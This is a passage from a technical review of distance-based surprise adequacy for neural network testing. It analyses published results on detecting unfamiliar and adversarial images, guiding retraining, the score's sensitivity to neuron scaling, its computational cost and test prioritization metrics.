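| EVA02-L | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.842 |

These AUROC figures suggest that class information helps with look-alikes, but the improvement may come from averaging, since both of the better scores also replace individual training examples with averages. Ouyang and colleagues' results on metal castings make this a serious possibility, because averaging over 20 neighbours helped much more there than changing the starting point.

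A closer test keeps the neighbours and adds only a class term. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the plain k-th neighbour distance with this score:

- distance to the k-th neighbour + distance to the nearest class − average distance to the other classes

They measured the distance to a class as the distance to its k-th nearest member, using the ten values the network computes just before softmax. With k = 1, the six-point example gives −2.5 for p, 0.5 for q, −1.5 for r and 36 for s. The class term moves q, which lies between the classes, above r, which lies on the far side of one class, while s still ranks highest.

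Raina and Schmah trained the networks on at most 5,000 MNIST digits. The table gives the AUROC at 5,000 digits for four kinds of unfamiliar image. The Bayesian results use averages over 500 versions of a network, each with weights drawn from a probability distribution.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary, distance only | Ordinary, with class term | Bayesian, distance only | Bayesian, with class term |
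|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.892 | 0.953 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.977 |
| Japanese characters | 0.893 | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.957 |
| Letters in computer fonts | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.944 |

For the ordinary network, the class term improved results on two kinds of image and worsened them on the other two. The same split appeared with 500 and 1,000 training digits, so it is unlikely to be chance. One explanation that fits the formula is that clothing and Japanese characters more often fall between the digit classes, like q, while the other two kinds more often fall to one side, like r. For the Bayesian networks, the class term improved 11 of the 12 results.

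This class term subtracts instead of dividing as DSA's does. It also measures every distance from the new input, as the trust score does. DSA measures its class gap from the reference point, and that gap acts more like a local unit of length.

Sun and colleagues' experiments show that adjusting a distance to its surroundings can make detection worse. They tested the local outlier factor, an older score that compares the density of the data around an input with the density around its neighbours. On the same CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.935, against 0.979 for the plain k-th neighbour distance. The local outlier factor doesn't use classes, so this is only weak evidence about the class gap in particular.

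Anyone who has calculated DSA can check the effect of the class gap with almost no extra computation. The own-class distance, a, is already available as the numerator, so the tester can rank the same inputs by a and by a/b and compare how early the unfamiliar ones appear in each ranking.

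## Does the score detect adversarial and corrupted inputs?

DSA separates altered images from ordinary ones very well on handwritten digits, but much less reliably on harder images. A successful adversarial example doesn't necessarily have a high score. If an attack moved an input of class A to the position of w in the six-point example, the network would misclassify it, but its DSA would be only 0.125. DSA detects an alteration only if the alteration moves the activation vector away from the training examples of the predicted class, so researchers have to test each kind of alteration separately.

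### The experiment of 2018

Kim and colleagues started from the 10,000 test images of MNIST and the 10,000 of CIFAR-10, and altered them with five existing attacks:

- FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step, in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely.
- BIM-A takes many smaller steps of this kind and stops as soon as the prediction changes.
- BIM-B takes the same steps but continues for a fixed number of them, well past the point where the prediction changes.
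- JSMA changes only the few pixels that most influence the prediction.
- Carlini-Wagner (C&W) searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

Each attack produced 10,000 altered images per collection. For each attack, Kim and colleagues trained a logistic regression detector on the scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images to estimate the probability that an image is altered. They then tested it on the other 9,000 of each. When DSA is the only input, this probability either always rises or always falls as DSA increases. The AUROC therefore measures how well ranking images by DSA separates altered from ordinary images, and training determines little more than whether a higher or lower DSA indicates an altered image.

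The table gives the AUROC when the activation vector includes every neuron, 320 for the MNIST network and 2,208 for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

On MNIST, a random altered digit scored higher than a random ordinary one at least 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 72% for images altered by the BIM-B attack.

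A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms in use, because altered images are usually much rarer than in this test, where they made up half the images. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered images and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 100,000 images are altered, it catches 90 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms.

The five attacks in the 2018 experiment also weren't designed to evade DSA, so the results don't show how well it would detect attacks that were. An attacker who knew about the score could look for changes that fool the network while keeping the activation vector close to training examples of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks on DkNN, which also relies on nearest neighbours, got many altered digits past its credibility check.

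### When the attack is unknown

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with activation vectors from one layer at a time. On MNIST, the AUROC was at least 0.97 for every layer and attack, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. Three of the four layers separated the FGSM images from the ordinary ones perfectly, plausibly because MNIST digits have a uniformly black background, where even faint noise produces activations unlike those of the training images.

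The choice of layer made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The table leaves out the three pooling layers, which condense the output of earlier layers, and two of the eight activation layers. The last column is the unweighted average over the five attacks.

| Neurons used | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation layer 1 | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.739 | 0.791 | 0.684 |
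| Activation layer 3 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.735 | 0.799 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| Activation layer 5 | 0.815 | 0.703 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| Activation layer 6 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.767 |
| Activation layer 7 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Activation layer 8 (deepest) | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.833 |
| All neurons | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.806 |

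The deepest layer was the best single layer for BIM-B, JSMA and C&W, but for FGSM it was far behind the third layer. Kim and colleagues write that single layers give much more accurate results than all neurons together. This is true of the best layer for four of the attacks, but for BIM-A no single layer matched the 0.729 achieved with all neurons.

The introduction to the 2018 paper reports AUROCs, not classification accuracies, of up to 100% for MNIST and 94.53% for CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from the best combination of layer and attack, but someone defending a network has to choose the layer before knowing which attack to expect.

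If these five attacks were equally likely, the deepest layer would be the best choice for this network, with an average AUROC of 0.833. Its worst result is about 0.70, on FGSM. Using all neurons raises the worst case slightly, to 0.717. Choosing a layer based on one attack is risky, because a tester who tried only FGSM would pick the third layer and then get 0.735 instead of 0.905 on BIM-B.

The tester could calculate DSA for several layers and flag an image if any score is high. This would catch more kinds of attack but would also produce more false alarms. Two layers that each flag 5% of ordinary images could together flag up to 10%.

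In 2018, Kim and colleagues concluded that DSA benefits from a deeper layer. They dropped this conclusion in the journal version after testing more networks. They found that the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, attack and type of surprise score.

### Corrupted images and repeated training

Training the same network design twice gives two different networks, because training starts from random weights and includes other random steps. Their activation vectors differ, so a good detection result on one network might be luck. Weiss and colleagues checked this in 2021 by training 100 networks of the same design on MNIST and measuring detection on each.

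The experiments used two sets of altered images. One contained FGSM examples made separately for each network, and the other contained the MNIST test images with more realistic corruptions, such as a change in contrast or an inserted object.

| Altered images | Score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.988 |
| Adversarial | Likelihood-based surprise | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.963 |
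| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.842 |
| Corrupted | Likelihood-based surprise | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.795 |

DSA did better than likelihood-based surprise on both sets and varied less from one network to the next. Its worst result on the corrupted images was 0.828. The printed minimum for the adversarial images, 0.046, is evidently a misprint, because the printed maximum of 0.988 and range of 0.023 imply a minimum of 0.965. It could also be a one-digit error for 0.946, but then the printed range would be wrong too. Either way, DSA detected the adversarial digits well on every network.

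A tester who trains this kind of network once can therefore expect a similar AUROC. A particular image may still get a different score each time, since two networks can have the same AUROC but rank images differently. The experiment also covers only one network design and one collection of digits.

Corrupted images were harder to detect than adversarial ones. Some corruptions may barely affect the activation vector, for example if the network has learned to recognise a digit at any contrast. DSA then gives the image a low score, which lowers the AUROC even though the network has classified the image correctly.

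### Harder pictures

The 2023 journal study extended the detection test to SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues trained each detector on 1% of the images and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for one layer per network, with DSA before the slash and Mahalanobis surprise after it. The second column is the network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Network | Accuracy | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
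|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36% | 0.990 / 0.826 | 0.989 / 0.818 | 0.964 / 0.935 | 0.987 / 0.954 | 0.968 / 0.859 |
| SVHN | 92.51% | 0.910 / 0.915 | 0.813 / 0.806 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.952 / 0.929 | 0.964 / 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.88% | 0.711 / 0.653 | 0.709 / 0.545 | 0.656 / 0.993 | 0.827 / 0.633 | 0.799 / 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.54% | 0.639 / 0.685 | 0.527 / 0.530 | 0.601 / 0.624 | not tested | 0.856 / 0.882 |

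DSA's average over the attacks falls from 0.98 on MNIST to 0.93 on SVHN, 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on CIFAR-100. Detection gets worse as the networks get less accurate, but four networks that also differ in design and in the layer used are too few to tell whether accuracy is the cause. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the sixth activation layer, which gave weaker results than the deepest one in 2018.

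On CIFAR-100, DSA detected BIM-A images with an AUROC of 0.527, which is close to guessing, but the attack largely failed. The network classified 44.36% of the BIM-A images correctly, compared with 50.54% of ordinary images. It classified none of the C&W images correctly, and DSA detected those with an AUROC of 0.856.

DSA and Mahalanobis surprise can give very different results. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis surprise separated the BIM-B images almost perfectly, while DSA did only moderately well. For C&W, DSA reached 0.799, but Mahalanobis surprise did no better than guessing. A layer can therefore contain evidence of an attack even when DSA detects it poorly.

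The journal study also included a much larger network, trained on ImageNet, but Kim and colleagues made no adversarial examples for it. The ImageNet results cover only the computation needed to measure surprise and the network's accuracy on ordinary images, so they are not evidence that DSA detects attacks on networks of that size.

### Why detecting alterations is not the same as finding errors

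In these experiments, the AUROC measures how well the detector separates altered images from unaltered ones. Weiss and colleagues state that it does not depend on whether the network classified the image correctly. Every unaltered image counts as a negative case, including those the network misclassifies.

The 2018 network misclassified 1,773 of the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Even a perfect detector of altered images would not help a tester find these errors.

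A perfect error finder, in turn, would not be a perfect detector of alterations. Suppose a score ranks every misclassified image above every correctly classified one, and is otherwise random. Let e₁ be the share of altered images that the network misclassifies, and e₀ the share of ordinary ones. If we pick one image of each kind, the altered image ranks higher for certain when only it is an error, which has probability e₁(1 − e₀). When both or neither are errors, it ranks higher half the time. Adding these up gives:

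- AUROC = 1/2 + (e₁ − e₀)/2

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 0.997 on the C&W images (e₁) and 0.177 on the clean images (e₀), so a score that perfectly identified misclassified images would have a ROC-AUC of 0.91. DSA reached 0.945 on the deepest layer. It could exceed 0.91 only because the test measures how well a score separates adversarial images from clean ones, not how well it finds errors.

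The difference is much larger for alterations that leave most predictions correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, built test sets from half ordinary inputs and half inputs from a changed source. Besides images, they used film reviews and Android apps that a network had to classify as malware or harmless. Some of the changes were natural, such as handwritten digits from another collection or apps from a later year than the training data.

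They report the network's accuracy on ordinary test sets and on the mixed sets. If the ordinary half of a mixed set is typical, we can work out the accuracy on the changed half. The formula above then gives the AUROC with which a perfect error finder would detect the change. The last two columns give these estimates.

| Changed half | Accuracy, ordinary set | Accuracy, mixed set | Accuracy, changed half | AUROC of a perfect error finder |
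|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial digits | 98.68% | 50.06% | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| Corrupted digits | 98.68% | 92.07% | 85.5% | 0.57 |
| Digits from another collection | 98.68% | 92.76% | 86.8% | 0.56 |
| Apps from 2018 | 99.23% | 96.33% | 93.4% | 0.53 |
| Apps from another collection | 99.23% | 84.48% | 69.7% | 0.65 |
| Corrupted film reviews | 87.57% | 74.99% | 62.4% | 0.63 |
| Customer reviews | 87.57% | 78.90% | 70.2% | 0.59 |

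Detecting the change and finding the errors are almost the same task for the adversarial digits, but very different tasks for the other inputs, where a score that found every error would look poor or nearly useless as a detector of change. Even with a perfect detector of change for the 2018 apps, a tester would have to label about 15 of them to find one error.

The same reasoning applies to the AUROC of 0.835 on corrupted digits in the 2021 experiment. If the networks there classified corrupted images about as accurately as this one did, most of the images that DSA flagged as corrupted were classified correctly. The AUROC is good evidence that DSA responds to unfamiliar images, but weak evidence that it finds misclassified ones.

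Zhang and colleagues measure how useful the selected inputs are to a tester, and find that the methods they compare rank in much the same order across the different kinds of change. They do not report how well DSA separates changed inputs from ordinary ones. Their classifiers are also small, with at most about 2.4 million adjustable weights, so the study does not show how natural changes to inputs affect DSA in larger networks.

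### Retraining on surprising images

In 2018, Kim and colleagues also asked whether surprise scores can help testers choose images for further training. For each attack, they grouped the adversarial examples into four overlapping score ranges, which all started at zero and extended to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a chosen upper limit. They drew 100 images at random from each range, trained the network on them for five more rounds, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial examples from that attack. They did this 20 times for each range.

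The next table gives the average accuracy on FGSM examples when DSA defined the ranges. It includes results from the 2023 journal study, which repeated the experiment with newly trained networks.

| Images drawn from | MNIST, 2018 | MNIST, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.65% | 12.29% | 6.13% | 8.01% |
| Lowest quarter | 15.60% | 24.57% | 14.86% | 15.63% |
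| Lower half | 19.67% | 28.03% | 14.64% | 14.78% |
| Lower three quarters | 26.37% | 27.67% | 13.81% | 13.98% |
| Whole range | 27.69% | 28.86% | 13.12% | 14.02% |

The best-known figure in the 2018 paper, an improvement in accuracy of "up to 77.5%", comes from the first column. Accuracy was 15.60% after retraining with the lowest quarter of the range and 27.69% with the whole range, a gain of 12 percentage points and a relative increase of 77.5%. The network retrained with the whole range still misclassified almost three quarters of the FGSM examples.

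On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, and the whole range gave the worst of the four results. When Kim and colleagues repeated the MNIST test for the journal version, the relative improvement fell from 77.5% to 17%.

The design also lacks a comparison with images chosen without any score. Drawing 100 images from the whole range is almost the same as drawing them at random from all the adversarial examples, since it excludes only those above the upper limit. The MNIST result therefore shows that choosing only low-scoring images can do harm, but not that choosing by DSA is better than choosing at random.

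In the journal version, Kim and colleagues withdrew much of the original claim. Retraining on images from the whole range of surprise did best in 39 of 66 combinations of network, attack and surprise score, but the differences were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy on FGSM examples whichever range the images came from. Kim and colleagues now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining. They think a high score suggests that an image was missing from the training data, but other missing images may matter more.

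Zhang and colleagues compared DSA with random choice and 13 other methods, selecting between 50 and 200 inputs each time. DSA was the worst of the 15 for retraining classifiers. On average, retraining on the inputs with the highest DSA lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, whereas retraining on inputs chosen by k-multisection neuron coverage, the best method, raised it by 4.37 points.

Much of DSA's poor average comes from the malware networks. On the mixed set with apps from 2018, retraining on DSA-selected apps lowered accuracy by 23 points, while retraining on randomly selected apps raised it by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues retrained these networks on the selected apps alone, so a small batch of very unusual apps could undo much of what the network had learned. For digits, they added the selected images to the original training set. On the mixed set with digits from another collection,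 DSA-selected images raised accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 6.0 for randomly selected ones.

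## Which choices change the score, and what does it cost to compute?

Two networks that make identical predictions can give the same images different DSA scores. The scores depend on the choice of layer, which made a large difference on CIFAR-10, as well as on how large each neuron's values are, on individual training examples, and on how many directions the activation vectors vary in. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many neurons and training examples the tester uses.

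### The scale of each neuron

Multiplying a whole layer's activations by ten leaves DSA unchanged, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron can change it. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its weighted inputs) by any positive number λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ, doesn't change the network's function. The neuron's activation becomes λ times as large.

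Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons with values h₁ and h₂, and the network predicts class A whenever 4 − h₁ − 0.2h₂ is positive. The training set has one input from class A at (1, 1) and one from class B at (5, 1), so the class gap is 4. A developer multiplies the second neuron's values by ten and reduces its outgoing weight from 0.2 to 0.02. The table shows two new inputs, y and z.

| Input | Vector before | DSA before | Vector after | DSA after | Network output, before and after |
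|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | (3, 1) | 0.5 | (3, 10) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| z | (1, 2) | 0.25 | (1, 20) | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The ranking reverses although the outputs are identical. In general z scores λ/4, so the developer could give it any positive score.

Copying a neuron has a similar effect. If the original layer had nine copies of the second neuron, each with a ninth of its outgoing weight, the own-class distance of z would be 3 instead of 1, and its score would be 0.75, again above y's. A neuron with outgoing weights of zero has no influence on predictions, but it still contributes to every distance. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the network's function affects the activations only by scaling, duplicating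 or adding neurons.

Trained networks probably won't end up with such extreme scales by chance. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares leaves only one possible set of similarities between activation vectors. For a single ReLU neuron, this choice gives the incoming weights (including the bias) the same sum of squares as the outgoing weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, pushes networks towards this balance but may not reach it. Lebeurrier and colleagues point out that training follows a different path when it starts from rescaled weights, so the final scales can depend on the starting point.

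Sun and colleagues' normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length, only partly solves the problem. With normalised vectors, y still scores higher than z after the rescaling in this example, but y's score falls from 0.79 to 0.53 and z's from 0.55 to 0.14.

Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation over the training set removes the effect of λ, because the standard deviation also becomes λ times as large. However, it magnifies neurons whose values hardly vary over that set, so a trivial deviation in one of them could dominate the distance. The code released by Kim and colleagues can leave such neurons out of likelihood-based surprise, using a variance threshold that defaults to 0.00001. Standardising also does not correct for copied neurons.

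*Latent Space Class Dispersion* avoids the rescaling problem by calculating DSA from the values just before softmax, one per class. No later weights can compensate for rescaling these values, so rescaling one would change the network's probabilities.

Adding a small constant to the denominator, as *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* does, means that multiplying all activations by the same number changes the score. If the activations are small enough, the constant dominates the denominator.

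### Dependence on single training examples

DSA uses one training example to measure a and one more to measure b, so a single bad example can change either distance. The original six-point example shows this for both distances.

A stray A at (−2.5, 0.5) lowers the score of the input r, at (−2.5, 0), just as the earlier stray lowered the score of s. The distance a falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and b rises from 4 to about 6.5.

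A labelling error has the opposite effect. If an annotator instead marks an A at (−1, 0) as a B, and the network learns to predict B for it, the class gap of (0, 0) falls from 4 to 1. The score of p, at (0.5, 0), then rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

The next table compares three remedies:

- use the second-nearest example instead of the nearest for both a and b
- keep the nearest reference point, but average the three smallest distances for both a and b
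- remove sparse points with the trust score's filter (k = 2, α = 0.25), applied to the predicted classes

| Input | Training set | DSA | Second-nearest | Average of three | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | Original | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| r | With stray A | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.625 |
| p | Original | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| p | With learned labelling error | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.125 |

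The filter restores the original scores exactly, and the scores from the second-nearest version hardly change. Averaging reduces the bad example's effect but still gives it a third of the weight. If two bad examples were close together, neither the second-nearest version nor this filter would work, so a tester with a noisy training set needs a larger k.

It may matter little whether the score averages the distances to several neighbours or uses the distance to a single, more distant one. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) found that the distance to the k-th neighbour and the average distance to the k nearest performed similarly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The exact value of k may not be critical either. For their own score, which is not DSA, Li and colleagues choose k from the size of each class and of the whole training set. This gives about the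 seventh neighbour for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Settings equivalent to anything from the 2nd to the 67th neighbour changed their results by no more than 2%.

Averaging has stronger evidence behind it than filtering. Ouyang and colleagues found large gains from averaging on metal castings. Jiang and colleagues turned the filter off for images because it didn't help. Filtering can also delete rare but valid examples, which averaging keeps.

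### Distances in many dimensions

Distances between random points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and in a long sum the large and small terms tend to even out.

If the activation vectors of each class scatter around a centre, with independent, normally distributed variation of standard deviation 1 in each of d directions, the squared distance between two members of a class averages 2d. The standard deviation of the distance itself falls from about 50% of its average for two directions to about 4% for 320 and 1.6% for 2,048.

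This makes a ratio of distances less informative. Let the centres of two classes be 10 units apart, so that the squared distance between members of different classes is about 2d + 100. Now take an unusual input whose position, apart from the usual scatter, is 10 units from the centre of its class. Its squared distance to the members of that class is also about 2d + 100. If we use these typical distances for a and b, the unusual input scores 1, and an ordinary input scores:

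- √(2d / (2d + 100))

| Directions (d) | Ordinary input | Unusual input | Chance variation in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 320 | 0.93 | 1 | 25 |
| 2,048 | 0.99 | 1 | 64 |

Nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than typical training examples, but their scores bunch together in the same way. Bunching alone doesn't change the ranking, but the input's own scatter can, because it shifts the squared distance to every training example, typically by √(2d) (last column). With ten directions this shift is tiny compared with the 100 units that the unusual input adds, but with 2,048 it is large enough that some ordinary inputs will outrank unusual ones.

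The table also shows why a fixed threshold doesn't carry over from one layer to another. A score of 0.9 would be unusual for an ordinary input in the first row but not in the second.

The number d counts the directions in which the vectors vary, and it can be far smaller than the number of neurons. If all 2,048 values in a layer are combinations of ten underlying quantities, distances behave roughly as they do in ten dimensions. Neural collapse is an extreme case, since the centres of ten classes span only nine directions. DSA successfully detects adversarial MNIST digits using all 320 neurons, which also suggests that those activations vary mostly in a few directions.

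Results from Li and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional activations still cause difficulty on harder data. For ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, their validation procedure reduced the weight of the atypicality score from the usual 0.2 to 0.01. They attribute this to long activation vectors combined with many classes and few examples of each, which leave every class sparse.

### How many distances, and how much memory?

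Let n be the number of training examples and m the number of test inputs. To score one input, a simple program measures its distance to every example of the predicted class, then the distance from the reference point to every example of the other classes. Together these make n distances, so the whole test set needs:

- m × n distances

For 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, that is 600 million.

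Storing the class gaps avoids the second search. With n training examples split equally among C classes, each test input then needs only n/C distances, or 6,000 instead of 60,000 when there are ten classes. But calculating all the gaps in advance takes n²(C − 1)/(2C) distances if the program measures each pair only once, which here comes to 1.62 billion. This reduces the total number of distances only when the number of test inputs, m, exceeds n/2, or 30,000 in this case. A program that instead calculates and stores each gap the first time a training example serves as a reference point never needs more distances than the simple program.

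Computing each distance takes longer when the activation vectors are longer, so using every neuron in a large network can take far longer than using one layer.

Storage is easy to work out at four bytes per number:

- 60,000 vectors of 128 numbers: 60,000 × 128 × 4 bytes, or about 31 MB
- 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers: 1,280,000 × 2,048 × 4 bytes, or about 10.5 GB

The second line corresponds to ImageNet and a last hidden layer of a common size. The class gaps add only one number per training example, about 5 MB for ImageNet.

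A faster program may need much more memory. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of eight parallel threads that each compare 32 inputs with 60,000 training vectors of 1,600 numbers. Holding all the differences at once takes up to 98.3 GB, although the training vectors occupy only 384 MB. The program can reduce this peak by using smaller batches, or by expanding the squared distance into ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² − 2v·u so that it holds only one number per pair of vectors.

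### Faster programs

The faster program that Weiss and colleagues released in 2021 computes many distances in one operation instead of looping over them, and can process several batches in parallel. It also runs each input through the network once, while the original did so twice, first for the prediction and then for the activations. Weiss and colleagues timed the scoring of 10,000 MNIST test images on two computers.

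| Computer | Original | Improved, one thread | Improved, several threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4:44 min | 24 s | 13 s |
| Desktop | 2:12 min | 25 s | 4 s |

DSA ran 33 times faster on the desktop, which made it quicker there than likelihood-based surprise (12 seconds). Weiss and colleagues ran each timing only once and left out preparation, such as collecting the training activations. A tester who scores a single test set also has to spend time on that preparation.

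In Weiss and Tonella's 2022 experiments, DSA took an average of 1,060 seconds to rank an MNIST test set, compared with 60 seconds for Mahalanobis surprise and about 1 second for scores based on softmax probabilities. Their MNIST vectors had 1,600 numbers, and these timings aren't directly comparable with those from 2021.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) reports computation times for 129 networks trained on digits, house numbers or traffic signs, with the activation vectors already stored. The original single-threaded method took 3,487 minutes, or 27 minutes per network. The multithreaded version took 100.5 minutes, or 47 seconds per network. A method that measures distances to class centres took under 3 minutes for all 129 networks.

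Li and colleagues published timings in 2026 for DSA and for their own score, which also searches for nearest neighbours.

| Data | DSA | Li and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 min | 13 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 min | 11 s |
| SVHN | 9 h 52 min | 35 s |
| ImageNet-100 | 8 min | 5 min |
| News articles (AGNews) | 36 min | 2 min |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia) | over 10 h | 19 min |

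Scores based on softmax probabilities took less than a tenth of a second on every dataset. Nearest-neighbour search does not have to be as slow as DSA was, since Li and colleagues' own score also uses it. They attribute DSA's slow times to the number of neurons, because their version of DSA used the activations of all intermediate layers, while their own score used only the last hidden layer.

The SVHN figures support this explanation. Its training and test sets require about 3.8 times as many distances as CIFAR-10's, but DSA took 34 times as long. The SVHN network was larger, so longer activation vectors could account for much of the difference.

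### Thinning the training set

Faster code doesn't reduce the number of distances, so Weiss and colleagues also tried keeping only part of the training set. They compared three ways of choosing it:

- Uniform sampling picks examples at random, which on average preserves their distribution.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the examples of each predicted class with the lowest likelihood-based surprise, in order to leave out noise and outliers.
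- Neighbour-free sampling goes through each predicted class and removes examples that are within a chosen distance ε of one it keeps.

With one third of the MNIST training set, uniform and neighbour-free sampling lowered the AUROC for detecting adversarial images by less than 1% on average over the same 100 networks as before, and unsurprising-first sampling lowered it by less than 2%. Uniform sampling, the simplest and fastest of the three, was also slightly better than the others at detecting corrupted images. The time to score an input fell in proportion to the size of the sample.

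Unsurprising-first sampling effectively filters out outliers, so its weaker result does not support filtering, at least on a clean dataset such as MNIST. Weiss and colleagues call for tests on noisy data, where removing outliers might help more, and on unbalanced data, where random sampling might leave too few examples of a rare class.

The argument for neighbour-free sampling is that removing one of two near-identical examples increases the distance to the nearest example by at most ε, so DSA should also change only slightly. The bound on the distance is correct, but the removal can shift the reference point to a different part of the class, where b may be quite different. Suppose we add an A at (0.1, 0) to the earlier variation on the six-point example, which has an extra B at (0, 3). A new input at (−2, 0.49), predicted A, has (0, 0) as its reference point and scores 0.69. If the sampling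 removes (0, 0) and keeps (0.1, 0), the nearest A is now (0, 1), and the score rises to 1.03. The results on MNIST suggest that such jumps are too rare or too small to matter much for detection there.

Thinning also tends to raise the scores, so a tester who uses a threshold has to set it again afterwards. If the data vary in D directions, keeping a third of the examples multiplies nearest-neighbour distances within a class by roughly 3^(1/D), which is about 1.12 for ten directions. The class gap usually grows less, because most of it is the space between the classes.

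### Approximate search

For very large training sets, a program can avoid comparing an input with every stored vector. A common method is to group the vectors into clusters in advance and search only the clusters whose centres are closest to the input. With 1.28 million vectors in 1,000 equal clusters, searching the ten closest clusters requires 1,000 distances to centres and 12,800 to stored vectors, about 1% of the number in a full search.

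Faiss, a widely used software library, offers both exact and approximate search. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that Faiss can search billions of images in milliseconds. On a single computer, that speed requires an approximate search that compresses the vectors and skips most of them, because a billion uncompressed vectors of 2,048 numbers would fill about 8.2 terabytes.

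Networks that label every part of an image need many nearest-neighbour searches per image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which detects unfamiliar objects in road scenes, compares the vector at each position in a grid with the stored vectors. The search time depends on the grid's resolution, the vectors' length and the number of stored vectors. Several ways of reducing the stored set worked well as long as enough vectors remained.

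DSA needs a separate search index for each predicted class because the reference point must come from that class. An approximate search can miss the nearest example and return one that is farther away, so it can overestimate distances. For a given reference point, overestimating a raises the score, while overestimating b lowers it. A tester can reduce these errors by calculating the class gaps exactly in advance, but the search can still return the wrong reference point and therefore the wrong gap.

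## Does it find a model's errors better than the model's own confidence?

A tester can read a network's confidence from its output layer with almost no extra computation, while DSA requires storing the training vectors and searching through them. The extra computation is worthwhile only if DSA finds errors that confidence misses or finds errors sooner. In most comparisons it does neither. DSA has done better than confidence on some sets of unfamiliar inputs and on two kinds of program code. In one large study from 2026, it did far better, but part of that result is hard to explain.

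### How to score a ranking

Test prioritization means ordering unlabelled inputs so that the misclassified ones come first. To compare scores, researchers rank a labelled test set without using its labels, then check where the misclassified inputs fall in the ranking.

The usual measure is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. If there are N inputs and M errors, and the errors are at positions T₁ to T_M in the ranking, then:

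- APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + T_M) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

Suppose a network misclassifies three of ten images, and two scores rank them differently.

| Ranking | Positions of the three errors | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 1, 3, 6 | 0.72 |
| Second score | 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| Best possible | 1, 2, 3 | 0.85 |
| Worst possible | 8, 9, 10 | 0.15 |

A random order gives 0.5 on average. The best possible value is 1 − e/2, where e is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, so even a perfect ranking scores lower when there are more errors. To compare networks of different accuracy, we can convert APFD into the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions:

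- AUROC = (APFD − e/2) / (1 − e)

The first score has an AUROC of 0.81 and the second 0.86.

APFD measures the whole ranking, but a tester usually labels only the top of it. If the tester can label only one image, the first score is better because its top image is an error, but if the tester can label four, the second is better because it finds all three errors and the first finds two.

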